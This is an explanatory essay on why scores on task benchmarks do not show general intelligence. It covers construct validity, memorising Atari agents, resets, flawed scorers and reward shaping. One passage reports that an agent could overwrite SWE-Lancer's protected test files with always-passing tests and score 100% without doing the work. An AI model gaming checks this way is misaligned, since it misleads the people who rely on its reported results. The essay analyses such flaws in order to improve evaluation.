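# Why success on many tasks does not establish general intelligence, and what else could be measured

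## What is a task-solving benchmark, and what is its score taken to show?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Researchers run a system on the tasks, count how many it completes and publish the score, usually next to those of competing systems. Companies and governments use these scores in decisions about adoption and regulation. People often treat a high score across many different tasks as evidence of general intelligence, meaning an ability that would carry over to tasks outside the benchmark. Critics dispute this interpretation. A score can be high because the tasks were easy, or because people did part of the work when they designed the test or wrote the software around the system. In those cases, the score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other tasks.

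### Agents, environments and rewards

Both sides of the dispute can describe a test in the same terms, which come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The *agent* is the system under test. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, including the rules, the starting state and the source of the rewards. A *reward* is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing by the designer's standard. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats until the test ends.

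In a maze with a prize, an agent observes at each step which neighbouring squares are open and tries to move left, right, up or down. It stays put if a wall is in the way. The reward is 1 on the step that reaches the prize and 0 on every other step. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, write such a run as a string of observations, rewards and actions, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. The agent is a rule, π, that takes the string so far and gives the probability of each next action. The environment is another rule, μ, that takes the string so far and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. These definitions don't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so a person pressing keys would count as one.

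The designer built the walls, placed the prize, and set the reward at 1 for reaching it and 0 for getting close, leaving the agent to choose only its moves.

Legg and Hutter remark that almost any game, problem or test fits this frame, and three very different kinds of AI test do:

| Test | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The text of one question | An answer | 1 if the answer matches the key, otherwise 0 |
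| Video game | The picture on the screen | A button press | Points gained since the last press |
| Software repair | A bug report, the program's code, the output of earlier commands | A command or an edit to the code | 1 at the end if the repaired program passes a set of tests, otherwise 0 |

The question set is the simplest case because each question ends after one action, whereas a repair may take many actions before there is any reward.

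### Why every environment is a task

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with its surroundings, it has to do with success at some objective, and it depends on adapting to different objectives and surroundings. They combined these features into a definition that AI researchers have cited ever since: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

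An agent has to find out what its goal is. If its builders fix the goal, the agent can only ever have that one. Explaining the goal in words works for people, but not for most other agents, and not well even for dogs. Legg and Hutter therefore borrowed the animal trainer's method and used reward to convey the goal. Because the reward comes from the environment, the goal is part of the environment too. Their "environment" is therefore a task, meaning a place together with a goal and a rule for giving rewards, and not just a place where an agent might pursue its own goals. Moving the prize to another corner of a maze creates a new environment, even if the walls stay the same.

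Read this way, the definition equates intelligence with doing well at a wide range of tasks, and a benchmark with many tasks in it looks like a small sample of exactly the right thing. (Legg and Hutter's own formal measure takes in all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.)

### The score and the scorer

A *task-solving benchmark*, then, is a fixed set of tasks with a scorer, and its result is the share of tasks completed or the total reward. The *scorer* is whatever decides that a task counts as completed: an answer key, a program that runs tests, a human judge or a second language model. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as a weighted average:

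Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all tasks μ in M

Here M is the set of tasks, R(π, μ) is the agent's result on one task, E is the average over repeated runs, and p(μ) is the weight of that task. If every task has the same weight and a result is either 1 or 0, Φ is the share of tasks completed. Hernández-Orallo also gives an alternative to the average, a worst-case version that keeps only the lowest result. A system that always solves 82 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 18 scores 0.82 by the average and 0 by the worst case.

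### Why the field settled on scores

AI researchers came to prefer scores partly because the field had previously relied on promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this preference to DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for much of the early work. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Projects of this kind kept falling short, the government cut its funding, and DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether the field was making progress. In the late 1980s they adopted the Common Task Framework, which gives all entrants the same concrete problem and the same data, then scores their entries on data they have not seen.

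*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) lists several advantages of benchmarks. Others can reproduce a result because the test set is fixed, and everyone uses the same one. Benchmarks are also inexpensive to rerun, easy to set up, and suited to many kinds of task. Human judges are expensive and subjective by comparison, and inspecting a program's code is impractical when the program is complicated enough. Benchmark scores also did not replace a better measure already in use. Hernández-Orallo cites a count of papers at a conference on AI and law, which found that more than 60% contained no evaluation at all in 1987, compared with 20% in 2011.

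Chollet criticizes the use of task scores to measure intelligence, but accepts them when the goal is to perform the task itself. If a company wants a program that sorts its mail, the share of letters sorted correctly is the right measure.

### From score to general ability

Some of what people infer from a score needs little argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a score is a fair estimate of how a system would do on further items of the same kind: the test items had no influence on the system, they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. Any stronger conclusion needs extra assumptions. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. The argument from task success to general intelligence leans heavily on A. It runs in three steps:

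1. **Completion:** the system completed these tasks.
2. **Ability:** so it has the ability that the tasks require.
3. **Generality:** so it has general ability.

A bad scorer can count a task as completed when it wasn't, as when tests pass a software repair that does not work. Most objections accept that the system completed the task but dispute that this shows the ability in question. The environment may be so forgiving that an agent acting at random would also do well, or the designer's rewards may lead the agent to the goal a step at a time. The harness, which is the software that supplies a model with prompts, memory and tools, may account for some of the success credited to the model. Even if the scorer never makes a mistake, the score may not measure the intended ability. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), it is still open whether the fixed grading rule of SWE-bench,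 a well-known software-repair benchmark, does so.

A good average score on a set of tasks may not show general ability, because the tasks may resemble one another in ways nobody noticed and the average can hide complete failure on some kinds of task. Adding more kinds is the natural remedy, but Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, doubts that it is enough. Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles could reflect general ability, or it could mean only that the system does well wherever the problem is short, fixed and similar to its training data. Counting the subjects doesn't show which explanation is right.

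Reynolds's main point is that having good grounds for each of two inferences does not give us good grounds for chaining them or, in his notation, Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁). Suppose one study shows that a model that passes a law exam also passes new exams of the same type, and another shows that people who pass law exams reason well about unfamiliar cases. Even if both studies are right, together they establish nothing about how the model handles unfamiliar cases, because the second study is only about people.

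### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A person's skill at a task is usually good evidence of general ability. Chollet observes that nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that they could have applied to something else. A machine can have the same skill because its programmers wrote it in, or because its developers supplied far more practice than any person could get. Hernández-Orallo thinks it fair to say that the research team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

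Skill at a task and the ability to acquire skills are two things to measure. Chollet bases his theory of intelligence on the ability to acquire skills. He concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range.

Legg and Hutter point out that most standard intelligence tests for people are static. They record what someone can do now, so they may underrate a quick learner with little schooling. A dynamic test would give feedback after each attempt and track the improvement. Legg and Hutter accept the distinction but think their definition of intelligence already accounts for learning, since an agent that could not learn would do badly over a wide enough range of environments. Whether doing well on an actual benchmark also requires learning depends on how unfamiliar its tasks are to the system,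 which is often hard to find out when the system has trained on much of the internet.

### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Inferring an ability from completed tasks depends on what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. This is hardly an issue for a ruler, which measures length directly. Reasoning cannot be measured directly, so a test of reasoning needs an argument that connects its scores to reasoning.

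Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply one. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

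Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Readily available data was the only source of tasks in 12.3% of the articles and a partial source in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest often cannot tell a real difference between two models from noise. Just over half (53.4%) presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

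That last figure may be too high, because it includes articles that only suggested their design reflected real use. The counts are also less precise than the decimals imply. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Errors of a few points would not change the overall pattern, but the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

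Bean and colleagues examine in detail the benchmark GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that its creators presented as a probe of informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they have reservations. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions were in their training data. Bean and colleagues also want more clarity when results on "math problems" are interpreted as evidence of "logical reasoning", which begins to turn a claim about a particular ability into a claim about a general one.

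*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the named concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

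BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy scores correlate more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias.

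A defender of general intelligence could argue that if models rank similarly whatever the tests are said to measure, one broad ability may explain the rankings. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dominant dimension may drive performance across many benchmarks and that their analysis does not account for it. But that dimension need not be intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Larger training runs, or more practice with exam-style questions, could also raise a model's scores across benchmarks.

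## How can an environment make a weak agent look capable?

Completing a task is evidence of an ability only if an agent without that ability would probably have failed. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden et al., 2022) uses an imagined navigation test to show how easily this condition can fail. An agent tries to reach a reward 100 times and succeeds 50 times, for a score of 50%. The testers then add 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If it succeeds in all of these, its score rises to about 95% (1,050 successes in 1,100 trials), although it is no better at navigating than before.

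The score rises because an average gives every trial the same weight, however easy it is. Burnell and colleagues suggest grouping trials by features that make them harder, such as distance to the reward, then averaging the groups' success rates. Suppose the original 100 trials fell into ten equal groups by distance, and the agent always succeeded in the five nearest groups and always failed in the other five. All 1,000 new trials would go into the nearest group, where the success rate is already 100%, so the average over groups would stay at 50%. Grouping only works if the testers know what makes a trial hard.

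Besides presenting easy trials, an environment can make a weak agent look capable by rewarding almost anything the agent does, repeating itself exactly, or letting the agent start again after every failure. The scorer may also accept wrong or empty answers.

### Rewards for almost any behaviour

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to close a door. The arm received a reward whenever the door was closed and nothing when it was open. They recorded the average reward per step throughout training. They also tested how well the finished agent could close an open door, on a scale from 0 to 1.

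In a door-closing task, an ordinary learning algorithm collected an average reward of 0.373 in training but scored 0.00 on the final test because it could not close the door. Sharma and colleagues point out that such an agent has an incentive to stay where the goal is already met and keep collecting reward. Once the door is shut, an agent that does nothing useful gets as much reward as a skilled one.

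They also ran an algorithm that learns to undo the task as well as do it, so that it can open the door and practise again. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the final test, but its average reward in training was only 0.329, partly because an agent that keeps opening the door gives up reward each time. The difference between 0.373 and 0.329 is well within the noise, since each figure is an average of five runs that varied a good deal. The reward alone therefore could not distinguish the agent that had mastered the door from the one that had learned nothing.

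### Environments that repeat exactly

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, that AI researchers use to test whether one program can learn many different games. Because the console had no source of randomness and each game in the original version of the test started in the same state, the same button presses always had the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of presses and repeating it without reacting to the screen, which engineers call open-loop control.

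Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe a program called the Brute that some of them wrote to exploit games that never vary. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of button presses it has tried and the points that followed. It needs to try a sequence only once to know exactly how many points it earns, because the game responds the same way every time. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally presses a random button in case that leads to a higher score. It cannot deal with a situation it has not already been in. In an earlier comparison, it still beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

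Machado and colleagues responded with *sticky actions*. At each step there is a fixed probability, ς, that the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. If the agent chooses action a at step t, the action that the game carries out is:

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, and A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

The paper sets ς, the probability that the environment repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, to 0.25. A memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, would then have about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly as planned. An agent that watches the screen is affected much less, because it can see that an action did not take effect and choose it again.

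They tested the Brute on five games with and without sticky actions, alongside DQN (Deep Q-Network), a neural network that learns to play from the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 games each program played in a run of 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, exact repetition | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact repetition | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
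| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When the games repeated exactly, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost more than 60% of its score on every game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. The test was fair because Machado and colleagues had adapted the Brute to estimate probabilities instead of assuming that every outcome was certain.

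Milder forms of randomness don't work as well. Some researchers made the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start of each game. But the game is still perfectly predictable after that, and programs like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the wait makes no difference.

Testing agents on games that repeat exactly can also rank two genuine learners in the wrong order. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone in which one version of an agent trained on unvarying games and another trained with small random disturbances. The version trained with disturbances did worse when the game was fully predictable but held up better when it was not.

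*Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for reinforcement learning research, made sticky actions the default. DQN and the newer algorithm Rainbow usually scored lower with them, but both still learned, and Rainbow stayed ahead. Sticky actions are therefore an easy way to detect memorised sequences. They are a much weaker test of whether an agent could handle a game it has never played, because DQN had trained on each of these games for millions of frames.

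### A fresh start after every failure

Most reinforcement learning tests *reset* the agent to the start every 100 to 1,000 steps. Resets take no effort in a simulator, and they make trials comparable because each trial begins under the same conditions. Outside a simulator, someone has to do things like reopening a door or picking up what the robot dropped.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much resets matter by giving the same basic algorithm either frequent resets or one every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. With frequent resets, it scored 1.00 at both closing a door and inserting a peg into a hole. With rare resets, it scored 0.00 at both. Its score at moving a mug around a table fell from 0.80 to 0.32.

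Their proposed explanation is that resets keep an agent close to the start and the goal, where it most needs to practise. Without resets, it wanders off. In their simulations, the gripper on the table drifted into the corners, and the peg got stuck around the box it was supposed to go into. The algorithm that learned to undo its own work did as well on the door as the one with frequent resets, but it still scored 0.00 on the peg, a task where none of the algorithms could replace the resets well.

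Frequent resets also hid a weakness. When Sharma and colleagues started the trained agents from random positions in the mug task, performance fell by 37.4% for the agent trained with frequent resets, and by 2% and 14.3% for two agents trained with rare resets. An agent that always begins in the same place may learn only how to reach the goal from there.

These experiments used simulated robots and 2021 algorithms, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact numbers. They also did not remove resets altogether, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out. It concludes that how agents would learn with no outside resets is still an open question.

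A designer can also make the world easier while the agent is learning. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, call this *environment shaping*, by analogy with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards. They used small grid worlds with tasks such as hunting deer or making an axe. In the hunting task, some deer walked towards the agent, and once it had caught those, only deer that ran away were left. In the factory task, other workers at first brought the agent the materials it needed, then gradually stopped.

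Training agents in worlds that changed at random, whatever the agent did, also helped. One task was to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. In a world where little changed, agents trained without resets solved 0% of the test tasks, and those trained with resets solved 12%. When ingredients kept appearing in new places, agents solved 70% without resets and 95% with them. One likely reason is that a changing world keeps an agent from getting stuck in one place. But too much change was harmful because it made planning ahead difficult.

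The Brute's environment helped it during the test, which inflated its score. Co-Reyes and colleagues made the environment friendlier only during training and always tested their agents in the original tasks, so a high score meant that the agent had learned to make salads. But the help still weakens any conclusion about the agent's ability to acquire skills, which is what Chollet wants to measure. The same learning algorithm ended up at 0% or 95% depending on the world it trained in, so whoever designed that world deserves part of the credit.

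### Scorers that accept wrong or empty answers

τ-bench is a test for AI agents that deal with customers, for example by changing a flight booking. Some of the customers ask for things the rules don't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rule and refuses. The scorer then checks that the booking records are unchanged.

When the correct outcome of a task is that the records stay unchanged, an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that this was true of 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that only returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, although it could not look up a booking or read a ticket rule. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 35%.

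We cannot tell from the GPT-4o agent's score whether it was more or less capable than an agent that does nothing. It passed 35 of every 100 tasks, and anywhere from none to all of those 35 could have required it to do something. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests would have settled the question.

Zhu and colleagues found several other ways to get credit without doing the work. A few τ-bench tasks only required certain text to appear somewhere in the answer, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any jobs.

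The scorer can also misjudge honest attempts. SWE-bench Verified is a version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench whose tests people have checked by hand. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect repairs. The leading systems' scores were so close that these errors made 24% of the top 50 places in the ranking wrong.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular, openly available benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability, or fail despite having it. Seven had scorers that did not reliably recognise success. These flaws are more worrying because many people had already had the chance to notice them.

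### Null agents as a control

The empty-response agent is a *null agent*, a baseline that does nothing, acts at random or repeats one action. Any score it gets requires no ability, and testers can measure that score before they publish the benchmark.

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench airline tasks. If a capable agent would always pass, it is only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely to pass a randomly chosen task as the agent that does nothing, so a pass is weak evidence of ability. A pass is much stronger evidence on a task that random play solves only once in 10,000 tries, because a capable agent is then 10,000 times as likely to pass as a random one.

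*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of small video games that come without instructions, and describes how the ARC Prize Foundation's software checks each game before release. One check plays at random for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that an agent could beat by accident. A longer check plays for 1,000,000 steps and must not beat any level after the first.

The software also draws a map of each level. It begins with the starting position, tries every available action and records the position that follows, treating identical positions as one. It repeats this for each new position until it has mapped the whole level or reached a limit on time or size. It then uses the map to calculate the probability that random play wins, or at least bounds on that probability. The designers accept a level only if a random player would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries.

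The designers accept occasional lucky wins on the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial, and give that level the least weight in the score. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries, about 28 times the limit on random wins.

The odds of winning by random play also depend on how many times the agent can restart, so a random-play figure means little without the number of attempts. Someone who played the first level of ls20 at random 246 times, restarting each time, would have an even chance of winning at least once. On a level that only just met the limit, 246 attempts would give a chance of about 2.4%.

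Testing an environment with a null agent only shows whether that agent's kind of incompetence can succeed. Neither an agent that does nothing nor one that acts at random would have exposed the weakness that the Brute exploited, because finding a good sequence of actions in an Atari game takes a long search. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent choosing at random among five buttons almost never presses the same one 50 times in a row, so even a million random steps may not reveal a level that can be beaten that way. Testers also need to run an agent that repeats one action.

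### Do simple strategies beat every public ARC-AGI-3 game?

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, makes a far-reaching claim about the 25 ARC-AGI-3 games that are open to the public. According to Liew, an agent could win every one of them without intelligent exploration:

- ten games with a single action, chosen blind;
- five with a single action, after seeing what that action does;
- eight by repeating one action between 50 and 200 times;
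- one by pressing the same button at least 30 times;
- one by trying a variety of actions.

If this is right, a high score on the public games is no evidence of how well an agent explores, which is one of the things ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

Liew's results call for caution because Liew is an independent researcher working alone, and some of the results conflict with what the designers say about the games. The ARC Prize Foundation says each game has at least six levels, so no single action should be able to complete a game. The eight games that supposedly require 50 to 200 presses have human baselines of 350 to 1,843 actions. It would be strange if pressing one button repeatedly were several times faster than a person who understood the game. Some of these "wins" may be wins of only an early level.

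Some wins are also the result of software errors. Liew found that in 18 of the 25 games, choosing a square on the grid without giving its coordinates crashes the game, and the software library then reports the crash as a win. Liew says that none of the paper's results for the agent rely on this. But the agent's most dependable win was in FT09, one of those 18 games. It came immediately after the library logged an error, and Liew acknowledges that its cause is unconfirmed.

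Liew's own null agent also casts doubt on the claim. It played each of the 25 games at random for up to 200 actions and won none. If one press of the right button were enough to win ten of them, we would expect a random player to win at least a few.

Even if every winning sequence on the list is real, that doesn't show that a weak agent would find it. A blindfolded person could follow directions out of a maze without being able to work them out. To look for short solutions, Liew tried all 399 sequences of up to three actions on each of 19 games, resetting the game before each attempt. An agent playing a game for the first time doesn't get 399 fresh starts. Liew also says that the real challenge is to discover the strategies from scratch.

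The claim also matters less than it first appears, because the Foundation never counts the public games towards official scores. It describes them as a demonstration and says they are easier than the private ones. It has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human games, which is the Brute's method except that a person does the search. Liew considers the private games the real test. Both sides agree that a high score on the public games is not good evidence of intelligence, and the disputed details of Liew's list don't affect that conclusion.

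### Scorers that reject correct answers

Scoring errors can also make a capable agent look weak. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use the Chrome browser on real websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. The scorer relied on parts of a page that had moved or disappeared. These broken tasks lowered the Chrome score of the best open-source agent at the time by 28 percentage points.

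In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced in 2024. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems are roughly 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the remaining problems, because OpenAI chose the audited ones for their difficulty. Still, flawed tests may have caused many of the failures on the audited problems. SWE-bench Verified also accepts some incorrect repairs, as we saw, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out for any particular model.

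According to Zhu and colleagues, a sound test must meet two conditions. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the scorer should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Each condition can fail in either direction. An agent can pass τ-bench without the ability by doing nothing, and a scorer can fail an agent that has the ability by rejecting a correct repair. Failure was also misleading in the robot arm example, because the algorithm that scored 0.00 at closing a door when resets were rare was able to learn the task when they were frequent.

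Testers can guard against misleading failures with the opposite of a null agent, a solver known to be capable, which ought to pass. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the task is possible. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation had ten members of the public attempt each game, and a game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. That rules out impossible games, but a model might still fail a possible one for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as difficulty reading the screen.

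## How much of the problem does the reward solve for the agent?

Even a scorer that makes no mistakes rewards only what its designer chose to reward, and that choice can make a task much easier or harder. The designer decides which outcome counts, and when and how finely to signal progress towards it. For example, a chess program could get a point only for winning, or it could also get a small reward for each piece it captures.

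*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two roles of reward. A reward defines the task, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it efficiently. Every test has to define its task, but bread crumbs are optional, and they reduce how much the agent has to search on its own.

### A corridor with and without hints

Imagine a corridor 20 steps long, with a wall behind the start and a prize at the far end. The agent can move one step forward or back at a time, and only the prize earns a reward. An agent with no plan might as well flip a coin at every step, except at the wall, where it can only go forward. Let h(k) be the average number of steps it still needs when it is k steps from the start. Its next step is equally likely to take it to k − 1 or k + 1, so:

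h(k) = 1 + ½h(k − 1) + ½h(k + 1), with h(0) = 1 + h(1) and h(20) = 0

The solution is h(k) = 400 − k², which means that the agent needs 400 steps on average from the start. (If it can waste a step by bumping into the wall, the average is 420.)

Suppose the designer adds a point for each step towards the prize and subtracts one for each step away from it. The agent only has to keep doing whatever earned the last point, and it arrives in 20 steps. In a corridor of 40 steps, it would take an average of 1,600 steps without the points and 40 with them, so the points help more on longer tasks.

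The designer could also give coarser hints, such as a point for reaching each marker, with markers every five steps. An agent that wanders at random but never goes back past the last marker it reached has to cross four short corridors. Each takes 5² = 25 steps on average, for a total of 100.

An agent could also reach the prize in 20 steps without hints by walking in one direction until something stopped it. The corridor without hints therefore separates a systematic explorer from an aimless one. When every step earns a point, an agent that cannot explore at all does as well as the systematic explorer.

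### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, can backfire. If the designer rewards steps toward the goal but doesn't penalize steps away from it, an agent can collect more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this type to added rewards that lacked a particular mathematical form.

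To use that form, the designer first chooses a *potential*, Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. When the agent takes action a and moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor, Φ could be minus the number of steps left, which is −20 at the start and 0 at the prize. If we ignore the discount, a step forward then earns 1 and a step back earns −1.

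The effect of these added rewards over a whole run is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except that of the starting state, s₀, appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these potentials cancel, provided Φ stays within fixed limits and is 0 wherever a run can end. In the corridor, the added rewards always total 20, whether the agent walks straight to the prize or never leaves the wall, so they cannot change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best.

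The condition is also necessary. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, designers can safely multiply all rewards by a positive number and add rewards of this form, but unless they know more about the environment, any other change may make a worse policy look best.

The theorem is about which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it. With the added rewards, an agent can tell after one step whether it is going the right way. So two agents can end up with the same policy and the same score, even though one found the way itself and the other followed the added rewards.

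How much the reward helps the agent depends on what the designer knew about the task. In a corridor, anyone can write a reward based on the distance left to the exit. In a maze, a reward based on straight-line distance would lead the agent into dead ends. A reward based on walking distance would lead it out, but a designer who can write down that distance from every square has already solved the maze.

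### A small penalty for thirst

Useful hints can also be hard for a designer to guess. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty, and it soon became thirsty again after each drink.

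Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Each assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and the animal learned from those numbers over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, rewarding the animal only for being fed, did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, and gave positive rewards for being fed.

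That difference of 0.04 encouraged the animal to drink even when it had not eaten. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. If it was too large, the animal spent far more time free of thirst but had lower fitness.

The penalty gave the animal a fact about its world, that it needs water in order to eat, which it would otherwise have had to discover. A computer search found the right penalty. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution did something similar by making activities such as exploration and play enjoyable. Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with limited abilities.

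These results make it harder to dismiss a machine's success just because its reward helped. People also start life with rewards they didn't choose and that suit their surroundings, and we don't usually count this against their intelligence.

### Taking the reward away

One way to find out how much a reward contributes is to remove it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. The agents' only reward was for being surprised:

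r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(xₜ₊₁) is a compressed description of the next screen, and f is a neural network's prediction of it from the current screen, xₜ, and the agent's action, aₜ. The worse the prediction, the higher the reward. As the network learns to predict familiar places, they give less reward, so the agent has a reason to go elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can give away what the game rewards. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can get a high score if its only reward is one point for every step it stays alive.

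Many of the curious agents made progress anyway. They outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with one method of compressing the screen, and in 70% with another. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew long enough to break the software running the game.

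Random play is a weak baseline, though, and curious agents failed to beat it in at least a quarter of the Atari games. In a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random agents. The study therefore shows that agents can learn useful behaviour in many games without seeing the score, but it provides much less evidence about how well they can play that way.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works because game designers guide players by showing them something new when they make progress. In Breakout, every hit changes the pattern of bricks, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has already seen many times. A curious agent therefore has a reason to avoid losing even if it cannot see the score. If this is right, removing the reward left much of the designers' help in place, because the layout of the game also guides the agent.

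Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing games with environments that nobody had designed to be interesting, but another of their experiments fits it. They placed an agent in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. An agent with no curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents, which sought out novelty, typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that changed channels at random whenever the agent pressed a button, providing constant novelty that did not help the agent find the reward. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached it eventually.

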